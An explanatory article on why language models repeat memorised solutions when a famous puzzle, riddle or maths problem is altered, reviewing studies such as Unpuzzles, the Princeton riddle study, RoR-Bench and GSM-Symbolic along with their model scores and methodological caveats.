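# Spurious correlations and memorised solution templates in language models: why a recognised puzzle can get the wrong answer

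## What does it mean to give a memorised wrong answer?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many language models can solve famous puzzles. But if someone changes one detail so that a different answer is right, a model may still give the old answer, and may repeat the old explanation too. Researchers have found this error in riddles, mathematics problems and everyday questions. It misleads people whose question resembles a well-known one. It also makes a model's ability harder to measure, because a high score on familiar problems may come partly from their presence in the training data.

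### The chameleon puzzle

An island holds 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Bogomolny's *Chameleons of Three Colors* traces the puzzle to the magazine *Kvant* in 1985 and to the 1989 Tournament of Towns competition, and lists three books that include it. The training data of a model that learned from text across the internet very probably includes the puzzle and its solution.

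The answer is no, which can be proved using the remainders when the three counts are divided by 3. A meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. These changes have the same effect on the remainder because they differ by 3. Every meeting therefore shifts all three counts by the same amount modulo 3, so counts that start with different remainders always have different remainders. The starting remainders are 1, 0 and 2, all different. If all 45 chameleons shared one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, so no sequence of meetings can produce that result.

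If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle can be solved without remainders. The 15 purple chameleons pair off with the 15 yellow ones, each meeting adds two maroon chameleons, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave the easy version to several models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no. It set out the remainders (now 0, 0 and 2), noted that their sum must always leave a remainder of 2, and ruled out every single-colour ending because, it said, such an ending has a sum of 1. But 47 leaves a remainder of 2, so the all-maroon ending has the same remainders the island began with. This arithmetic slip occurs at the step where the original proof reaches its contradiction, and the model never tried simply pairing the equal groups.

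OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, but its borrowed argument did not prove it. It tracked a quantity that meetings leave unchanged modulo 3, found that only the all-maroon ending was consistent with it, and concluded that a single colour was possible. Such an argument can only rule endings out, so it does not show that the all-maroon ending is reachable. Bogomolny gives a general rule that would complete the proof, that a single colour is possible whenever two of the counts share a remainder modulo 3, but o1 neither used the rule nor described any meetings. Both models date from 2024, and newer models in the same tests did better overall.

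Here, the 13, 15 and 17 version is the *original problem*, the well-known one that is likely to be in the training data. The 15, 15 and 17 version is an *altered problem*, which changes the original slightly so that it has a different right answer or method. Gemini's reply is a *template recall error*, in which a wrong answer to an altered problem follows the solution to the original. Malek and colleagues use "reasoning delirium" for cases where a model reproduces the old solution almost whole. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) call the error "phantom recall".

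To test whether Gemini was unable to solve problems of this sort, Malek and colleagues wrote a version with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. This is a *same-logic control*, which has the logic of the altered problem but new wording and a new setting, so it does not resemble the original. If a model solves the football version but fails the altered chameleon problem, the familiar wording is a more likely cause than an inability to solve such problems.

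### Rules and stored answers

Developers build a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for non-specialists. In *pretraining*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next token more probable. Either learning a general rule or memorising a sentence can raise that probability.

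In *post-training*, developers refine the model, which may involve further training on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check that the answer is correct. A *reasoning model*, such as o1, is trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro is not a reasoning model. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A model without the chain of steps answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean.

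A model is *overfitting* when it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A student who has learned the remainder rule and a student who has learned only that the answer to the chameleon puzzle is no will both get the original right. NRICH, a mathematics education site, pairs the original with a version that has 12 green, 15 brown and 18 yellow chameleons. The second student will answer no again, but the answer is now yes. One yellow and one green meet and turn brown, which leaves 11 green, 17 brown and 17 yellow. The browns and yellows then pair off, and after 18 meetings in total every chameleon is green.

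A large model may be partly like both students. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide what a model holds into information about a particular dataset and information about the process that generated the data, which they call generalisation. In hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found that memorisation grew until it filled a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and declined as the models began to generalise. Large models can also memorise passages without overfitting, even when developers have removed most repeated text from the training data (*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, 2025). One model may therefore hold both the remainder rule and a stored "no", and the wording of the question may help determine which one shapes the reply.

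A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording, format or setting that triggers a stored answer and that a model can detect without working out what the question requires. One example is chameleons in three colours, which are associated with the answer "no" in the training data. This association is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the data but is not what makes the answer right. A *solution template* is a stored answer or sequence of steps for a familiar kind of problem, such as "take remainders modulo 3, show that they never match, answer no".

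A cue can also lead a model to the wrong answer when the question isn't based on a famous puzzle. Early in 2026, most models recommended walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the short distance as the cue and the need for the car as the fact that should decide the answer.

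Researchers usually measure a model's ability with a *benchmark*, a set of test problems with known answers, and report the share the model gets right. *Benchmark contamination*, the presence of test problems or their duplicates in the training data, can make this score overstate how well the model solves new problems. An *exact duplicate* repeats a test problem word for word, while a *semantic duplicate* is worded differently but still teaches how to solve the test problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The training data contained a program that did the same job with different variable names and another way of looping.

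Training data can contaminate a test without containing any of its problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work out the next problem, while the second can complete a pattern. Contamination and template recall can share a cause and still have opposite effects on scores, because a stored solution helps with the original problem and hurts with the altered one.

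### Three kinds of edit

What a failure reveals depends on how the experimenter changed the problem. The chameleons supply an example of each kind of edit.

| Chameleons | Remainders modulo 3 | Single colour possible? | Edit to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13, 15, 17 | 1, 0, 2 | No | None |
| 16, 18, 20 | 1, 0, 2 | No | Keeps the answer |
| 12, 15, 18 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes, after one preparatory meeting | Changes the answer |
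| 15, 15, 17 | 0, 0, 2 | Yes, at once | Makes the problem trivial |

Editing a puzzle without changing its answer tests whether a model depends on particular words or numbers. Failure suggests that it does, or that it is generally unreliable on such problems. Success is weak evidence against memorisation, because a stored "no" is also correct for 16, 18 and 20.

When an edit to a familiar puzzle changes the correct answer, readers can see whether a model has repeated the memorised one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used this principle to write 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, keeping the structure of the reasoning but changing the answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered each of 279 difficult competition problems twice. Both versions had new answers, but the original method still worked in only one. The version where it fails is a better test of whether a model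 checks that a method applies, but it is also harder by design. A lower score on that version therefore reflects both recall and ordinary difficulty, and separating them requires reading the wrong answers.

Edits that make a puzzle trivial usually change its answer. They also leave nothing hard to do, so weak mathematics is a poor explanation for a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person changes the state of every locker, the second changes every second locker, and so on, which leaves ten lockers open. Malek and colleagues stopped the procedure after two people, which leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

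The failure rate on such edits is harder to interpret. All ten models that Malek and colleagues scored did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, but the people writing those versions were instructed to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if they did not. The failure rate therefore describes edits that people selected because they misled large models. The same-logic controls were selected in the opposite way, since a rewritten problem was kept only if the model that rewrote it could also solve it. Some of the gap between the two sets may come from this selection.

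Even a correct answer to an altered problem can mislead, if the model would have given that answer anyway. Li and colleagues deal with this by asking questions in pairs. In one version of the car-wash question the car needs washing; in the other the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. *Selectivity* is how much a model's choice changes when the fact that should decide it is removed:

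S = p(drive, when the car must be there) − p(drive, when it need not be)

A model that switches its answer every time scores 1. One that always answers "drive" or always answers "walk" scores 0. A model that answers "drive" in 95% of the first cases and 40% of the second scores 0.55, although its accuracy on the first question alone is high.

### Memorising a text, an answer or a method

To memorise a text is to be able to reproduce its wording. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of riddles and their altered versions, tested this by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, however. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out that a capable model can guess a predictable ending to a text it has never seen. To claim that a model has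 memorised a passage, they therefore require the model to give it a higher probability than comparable passages from outside the training data. A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens.

The correction can be large for short passages. In tests on Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, reproduced ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. Riddles are short, so this warning is particularly relevant to them. A failed continuation is also inconclusive, since the model may have memorised the passage in a form that the prompt did not elicit.

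A model can retain an answer without retaining the text it came from. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model reproduces the content of a training passage in completely different words. A stored link from "the chameleon puzzle" to "no" is closer to factual memorisation. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. A model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but its output then said that the number of feet in the question could not be negative and gave 100 − |−1| as 20. That expression equals 99, so the 20 did not come from the calculation.

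A memorised method is often useful. The remainder argument, for example, solves many versions of the chameleon puzzle. But a model can give a wrong answer when it applies the steps without checking that they fit the problem. Huang and colleagues describe a problem in which ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the altered problem, the three present in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36.

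Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, correctly inferred that the three must sit together, but dropped the condition about the middle seat and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 trials, and 30% of its mistakes came from this same reasoning, so a model may recall the template on one attempt and not on the next. Because the old method leads to the old answer here, we can't tell from the final number whether the model had memorised the method or the answer. On other puzzles, a recalled method may produce a new wrong number, which we wouldn't find by searching for the original answer. It may also produce a correct one, as it did when o1 solved the chameleon puzzle.

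## Do models give the old answer to an altered riddle or logic puzzle?

Most tested models often give the old answer to an altered puzzle, but the rate varies greatly between models. The main experiments compare each model's scores on well-known puzzles with its scores on altered versions, which are usually easier.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is one night after Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle*, a June 2026 study from Princeton University, uses 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles. The researchers collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a literal answer correct, while keeping the sentence structure and length close to the original.

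Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, without extended reasoning. The instructions were to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones.

| Model | Originals right | Altered riddles right | Originals recited almost word for word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
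| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, where the average score was 50.7%, but scores varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, and without it the average falls to about 46%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the originals and the worst on the altered riddles, on which Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by more than 20 points. Newer models did not always do better. Google's score on altered riddles rose from 47.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's fell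 from 46.1% with GPT-4.1 to 43.3% with GPT-5.4.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies and labelled each one as literal or "inventive", meaning that it relied on a pun, a hidden assumption or some other trick. A person who independently labelled 240 of the replies mostly agreed with it. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% applied a trick that the question did not need, which shows that the models were treating plain questions as riddles. Some of these answers will have repeated the old answer, but the figure also includes any that used a newly made-up pun, so it does not measure how often models recalled a template.

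The last column of the table gives better evidence that stored riddles played a part. It shows how often each model could continue an original riddle when given its first 40%. All nine models could complete the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo). In the altered version, the speaker has a mouth, ears and a body, so the answer is a person.

The researchers then tested whether reciting a riddle more closely went with better or worse answers, after allowing for differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity between a model's continuation and the real text multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered version. General skill with riddles should raise both odds, whereas a stored solution explains why one rose and the other fell.

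The link is still a correlation, because nobody has tested it by adding riddles to a model's training data or removing them. A model that has memorised a riddle can also still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many original riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered more than twice as many altered ones correctly.

### Does the wording invite a trick?

Altered riddles are strange questions. Somebody who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to expect a clever reply. Another item in the Princeton set asks what looks like a cat, acts like a cat and is called cat. A model that answers such a question as if it were a joke might be responding sensibly to an odd request.

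The researchers first respond by scoring the answers more leniently. Before the experiment, they had registered a plan to accept only one answer per item. They then found that some altered riddles also had a valid trick answer and some originals had a valid literal one, so they rescored everything with a longer list of acceptable answers. One altered riddle describes a boat full of people with more than a single person on board and asks how that is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full, but the lenient scoring also accepts that some passengers are married, which plays on the other meaning of "single". The averages of 84.9% and 50.7% come from the lenient scoring, and the gap between the original and altered riddles was wider under the strict scoring.

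Lenient scoring only partly answers the objection. It gives credit for a trick answer that works, but not for one that fails, even if the riddle's wording prompted the model to give a trick answer. Better evidence comes from the 100 adults who answered the same questions on paper at Princeton. Each person received three original riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit. Under the lenient scoring, they got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right, whereas the models did better on the originals. People used a trick in only 11.6% of their replies to altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. If the phrasing alone made a literal answer unnatural, people should have avoided literal answers too.

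A second version of the objection is that a model treats the altered detail as a typo and answers the question the user seems to have intended. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this with RoR-Bench, a set of simple problems in Chinese. Seventeen native speakers collected brain teasers and children's reasoning puzzles, then changed each one slightly so that it needed a completely different line of thought. They could not just change the numbers. One suggested edit was to replace a black box with a transparent one, so that its contents are visible.

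The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems. On average, the accuracy of 23 models from 2024 and early 2025 was 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30%, which was the highest score on the altered set. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 86% to 23%.

Yan and colleagues then repeated the test, telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be taken literally. Accuracy on the altered problems rose but remained 47 points below the original scores. The instruction helped o1 more than most, raising its accuracy from 30% to 41%, while DeepSeek-R1 gained less than 4 points. Models mistaking the changes for typos therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but not most of the gap. A manual check of o1's replies supports this, finding 12 cases out of 314 in which o1 partly noticed the unusual detail and then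 assumed the usual version anyway.

Thirty-two of the text problems had no solution. One was about which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. Without the extra instruction, no model recognised more than 15% of these problems as unsolvable. The benchmark also has 57 pairs of image problems, many drawn from famous optical illusions. Each pair changes either the picture or the question so that the standard explanation of the illusion is no longer the answer. Average accuracy fell by 35 points after the change.

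Some of the answer keys are open to dispute, however. In one original problem, a police officer sees a thief 100 metres ahead and chases him at 5 metres per second, while the thief runs at 3. The officer gains 2 metres every second and needs 50 seconds. In the altered problem the thief has not noticed the officer, and the key gives 100/5 = 20 seconds. This assumes that the thief is standing still, which the problem does not state, so 50 seconds is also a defensible answer. Yan and colleagues required every altered problem to have only one reasonable answer, and reviewers checked each pair, but this example suggests that they did not catch every ambiguity. A handful of such items could not produce a 52-point gap, but they make its exact size less certain.

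### Hard puzzles made trivial

An altered puzzle with an obvious answer leaves less room for such disputes. The chameleon and locker problems belong to a set called Unpuzzles, which Malek and colleagues published in July 2025. It contains 97 well-known puzzles, each with a trivial version that differs as little as possible from the original. Four people graded ten models' replies. For eight of the models, they also checked the written solutions for material from the original puzzle and counted the wrong answers that repeated the old solution almost entirely.

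| Model | Originals right | Trivial versions right | Drop in points | Wrong answers that copied nearly the whole old solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 | Not counted |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 | 22 of 97 replies |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 | Not counted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 | 14 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 | 20 of 97 |
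| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 | 25 of 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 | 26 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 | 36 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 | 31 of 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 | 40 of 97 |

The drops in the table come from subtracting the published scores. The paper's text gives a smaller range, 9.1 to 54 points, which does not match those scores.

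The last column is closer to a direct count of template recall errors than anything in the riddle study, because the graders read the reasoning as well as the answer. Copies of nearly the whole old solution made up 28% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wrong answers, the lowest share, and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, the highest. The graders left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave an answer with little explanation. Malek and colleagues note that these models' wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

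One of o1's replies shows what a nearly complete copy looks like. A famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option because it fits the description. But two things can never be more probable together than one of them is alone:

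P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

The classic Linda problem asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first option is at least as likely because it includes every case of the second. The altered problem adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second option is now certain because the problem gives it as a fact. o1 recognised the Linda problem and answered the classic question instead. It set out the two classic options, correctly explained the inequality between them and chose bank teller.

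Other replies mixed reasoning from the original puzzle with details of the altered one. In one original, a drawer in the dark holds ten pairs of green socks, ten of black and eleven of blue. Four socks guarantee a match, since three could all be different colours. In the trivial version every sock is green, so any two match. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply used worst-case reasoning, as in the original solution, but treated the ten pairs as all different from one another and gave the answer 11. This reasoning seems to come from a harder sock puzzle.

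To find out how much of the failure came from familiar wording, Malek and colleagues compared 64 of the trivial puzzles with controls that had the same logic, like the one about football fans. They chose puzzles whose answer was a number or a simple category. All nine models in this test did better on the controls than on the trivial puzzles, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, scoring 33% on the trivial puzzles and 52% on the controls. o1 scored 77% on the original puzzles, 50% on the trivial versions and 59% on the controls.

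The familiar wording therefore seems to have hurt every model, but it doesn't explain all of their failures. GPT-4o got almost half of the controls wrong, although these had supposedly obvious answers and did not resemble a famous puzzle. Some of the rewritten problems may have been unclear, and some models may have been careless with any question that looked like a puzzle. The researchers also selected the controls in a way that favoured higher scores on them, so the wording's true effect may be smaller than the 5 to 19 points.

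OpenAI's o3 showed no drop on this 64-puzzle subset. It scored 73% on the originals, 75% on the trivial versions and 80% on the controls. The other 33 puzzles cannot explain its 13-point drop on the full set, because the two sets of scores are inconsistent. A score of 87.6% on all 97 originals is 85 right answers, and 73% on the 64 is 47, which would leave 38 right answers among only 33 puzzles. The scores must come from different replies or different grading, so o3's drop remains uncertain. It still has a clear advantage over the other models, because it had the highest score on the trivial puzzles in both comparisons.

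### More puzzles, and a Monty Hall problem in reverse

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 altered puzzles and found similar results for models released between October 2024 and May 2025. Three people graded the replies of six commercial models. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller models that anyone can download solved between 22.1% and 49.7%. The researchers describe the leading models' accuracy on the 25 original puzzles as close to perfect.

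In one of their examples, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, which is 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered puzzle, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They follow one another round and never meet, so the chance is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

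The models' answers to the ant puzzle fit the typo explanation at least as well as they fit a memorised solution. The question has the ant pick a direction at random but also fixes that direction. One model explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable way to correct a confusing sentence. A low score on altered puzzles therefore does not directly measure how often models recall a memorised solution.

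The Monty Hall problem can be altered without any awkward phrasing. In the classic version, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide the car and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) presents a version in which two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one of the sheep because its billionaire owner will pay a fortune for its return. The contestant can recognise this "golden" sheep, but the host cannot. After the contestant picks a door, the host chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep and opens one, revealing the ordinary sheep.

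The first door was equally likely to hide each of the three prizes, and each case leads to a different chance of seeing the ordinary sheep:

| Behind the contestant's door | What the host can open | Chance of this case and of seeing the ordinary sheep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden sheep | Only the ordinary sheep | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | Only the golden sheep | 1/3 × 0 = 0 |
| Car | Either sheep, at random | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |

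Once the ordinary sheep has appeared, the chance that the contestant already has the golden one is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the famous answer to the classic problem. Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without extended reasoning.

This altered problem is hard, unlike a riddle with its trick removed. A model could also answer "switch" because of an ordinary mistake in probability, particularly as the question offered only three possible answers. Another comparison from the same study makes the result more persuasive. The models were close to perfect on most of the familiar versions of classic probability paradoxes, but average accuracy fell by more than 20% when Avena and colleagues disguised the paradoxes in a new story with the same structure. Recognising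 a problem apparently helped the models when the old answer was right, much as reciting a riddle was associated with better answers to the original.

All the commercial models in these experiments were available by June 2026. The error rates reported may not hold for later models, especially because Gemini 3.1 Pro already avoided most of the errors its predecessor made on the same riddles.

### A case where models did not return to the original solution

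Logic-grid puzzles give clues about a row of houses and ask who lives in each one, where they come from, what sport they like and so on. The complete set of clues allows only one arrangement. Removing a clue may allow several, and a model that had memorised the published puzzle might then favour the published solution. Hou and Tang tested for this preference in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (November 2026) and reported that they did not find it.

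They took 48 puzzles from a public benchmark and removed clues until each had two, three or four solutions. In one, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in three houses, and the remaining clues determine everything except whether Eric likes soccer and Peter basketball, or the other way round. They told the models that any arrangement fitting the clues was acceptable. Each model answered 32 times, which showed whether it gave one solution more often than the others.

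The models favoured certain solutions, and different models often favoured the same ones, but these were not especially likely to be the published solutions. Among four of the models, the published solution accounted for 32% to 37% of the cases in which two models shared a favourite, compared with 42% if the models had chosen at random. Hou and Tang also shuffled the order of the clues and of the listed options, then compared how often three of the models gave the published solution with a forecast that ignored which solution was published. The differences were between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

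The order of the options in the prompt had a much larger effect. The models tended to give the solution a person would reach first by filling in the grid and trying the options in the order listed. When Hou and Tang reversed the lists, the share of replies giving the first solution under the new order rose by 30 to 52 points in all six models they tested. Two models can therefore agree on an answer because they approach the problem in the same way, without either having memorised it. Several models that make the same mistake on an altered riddle may likewise share an approach rather than a memorised answer.

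The result does not contradict the riddle experiments, because the published solution was still correct after the edit, so a model that returned to it would not have made an error. No one knows whether these models saw the puzzles in training, and a benchmark grid puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter is much less famous than the echo riddle, which all nine models in the Princeton study could recite. The null result does challenge the idea that models tend to give the published solution to any public puzzle.

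### People get stuck too

People can also carry an old solution over to a problem that it doesn't fit. The best-known demonstration is a series of experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars of fixed sizes. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the first jar once, and then pour off enough to fill the smallest jar twice:

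127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same recipe solves the next several problems. A later problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a goal of 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long recipe used it here, while those who had not generally saw the short way.

A later problem resembles an altered riddle more closely. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the goal is 25. The recipe now gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but a single subtraction, 28 − 3, gives 25. Many people who had practised the recipe failed to solve this problem. Psychologists call this fixation on a familiar method the *Einstellung* effect, from the German for a mental set or attitude.

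People therefore fixate on old methods too, although they acquire the habit differently from language models. Luchins's participants picked it up from a few problems in a single session. The models in the riddle experiments received each item in a separate request, so any habit came from their training. The jar problem also lets people check their answer. Anyone who ends up with 42 units can see that this is not the required 25, and so gets stuck. The riddles have no such number to check against, so a model can give a wrong answer with full confidence.

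People in the Princeton study also had a default, which was to take questions literally. They gave literal answers on 63% of all trials, and 57.6% of their errors on the original riddles came from taking a trick question literally. Altered riddles require a literal reading, so this habit must have contributed to people's score of 80.5% on them. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because people also adjusted more than the models did to what the question required. People used a trick in 63.3% of their replies to originals and 11.6% of their replies to altered riddles, a drop of about 52 points. The models' rate fell by 33 points, from 82.7% to 49.7%.

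But the models and the human participants did not start with the same knowledge. The models could recite up to 43% of the original riddles, while the researchers excluded the few human replies from people who already knew the riddle. Most participants therefore had no memorised answer to mislead them. Their results show that the altered questions make sense to people who haven't seen the originals. To find out whether knowing the originals would also mislead people, researchers would have to give the altered riddles to people who had learned the originals first.

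## Does the same error appear in mathematics, science and medicine?

The same error appears in mathematics, science and medicine, but it is harder to recognise than in riddles. Taking the trick out of a riddle makes it easier, so a wrong answer stands out. Editing a mathematics or science problem often makes it harder, and a model may then fail for ordinary reasons. Some of the best-known experiments also leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that repeated the old answer would have been correct.

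### Old problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In one, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the solver must work out that there are 14 balls. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned this and 99 other GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with placeholders. They then filled in new values to make 50 versions of each problem, all solved by the same steps. The values had to fall within set ranges and meet conditions such as giving a whole-number answer.

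Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all available in 2024. The models handled new names fairly well but new numbers less well. For 21 of them, the score on the original problems was above the middle of their scores on the new versions. With both names and numbers changed, Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

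A re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, disputed the evidence from the number swap. It argued that scores on sets of only 100 problems vary a good deal by chance. If a model has probability p of solving each of N problems, and the problems are independent, the standard deviation of the number it solves is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

Phi-3.5-mini solved 88% of the 100 original problems and 82% of the new versions. The standard error of the original score is about 3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 93%, which includes the score on the new versions.

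The new numbers also tended to be larger. In the toy template, the total ranged from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template could never produce the original problem, which had 62 toys and 14 balls. Models make more mistakes when adding larger numbers. For this one template, the re-analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop across the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was under one point.

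Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that two of their models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Their own significance test had treated the score on the 100 originals as exact, and they accepted that the drop was not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Scores fell for many models, but this adds little evidence because they all answered the same 100 originals. If the new versions were slightly harder, most models would lose a few points without having memorised anything, so the number swap is weak evidence of memorisation.

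Changing the numbers in a much simpler problem had a far larger effect. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) posed this problem with several pairs of numbers, none above 7. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was wrong almost every time with one pair and right almost every time with another, in 60 attempts at each. Chance cannot explain this difference, because the standard deviation of a score over 60 attempts is at most 6.5 percentage points.

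The problem was no harder with one pair of numbers than with another. As a check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sibling problem's opening sentence and asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models solved these reliably with every pair of numbers, so they could parse the sentence and do the addition. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had higher average accuracy on the original question, but it still varied widely with the numbers.

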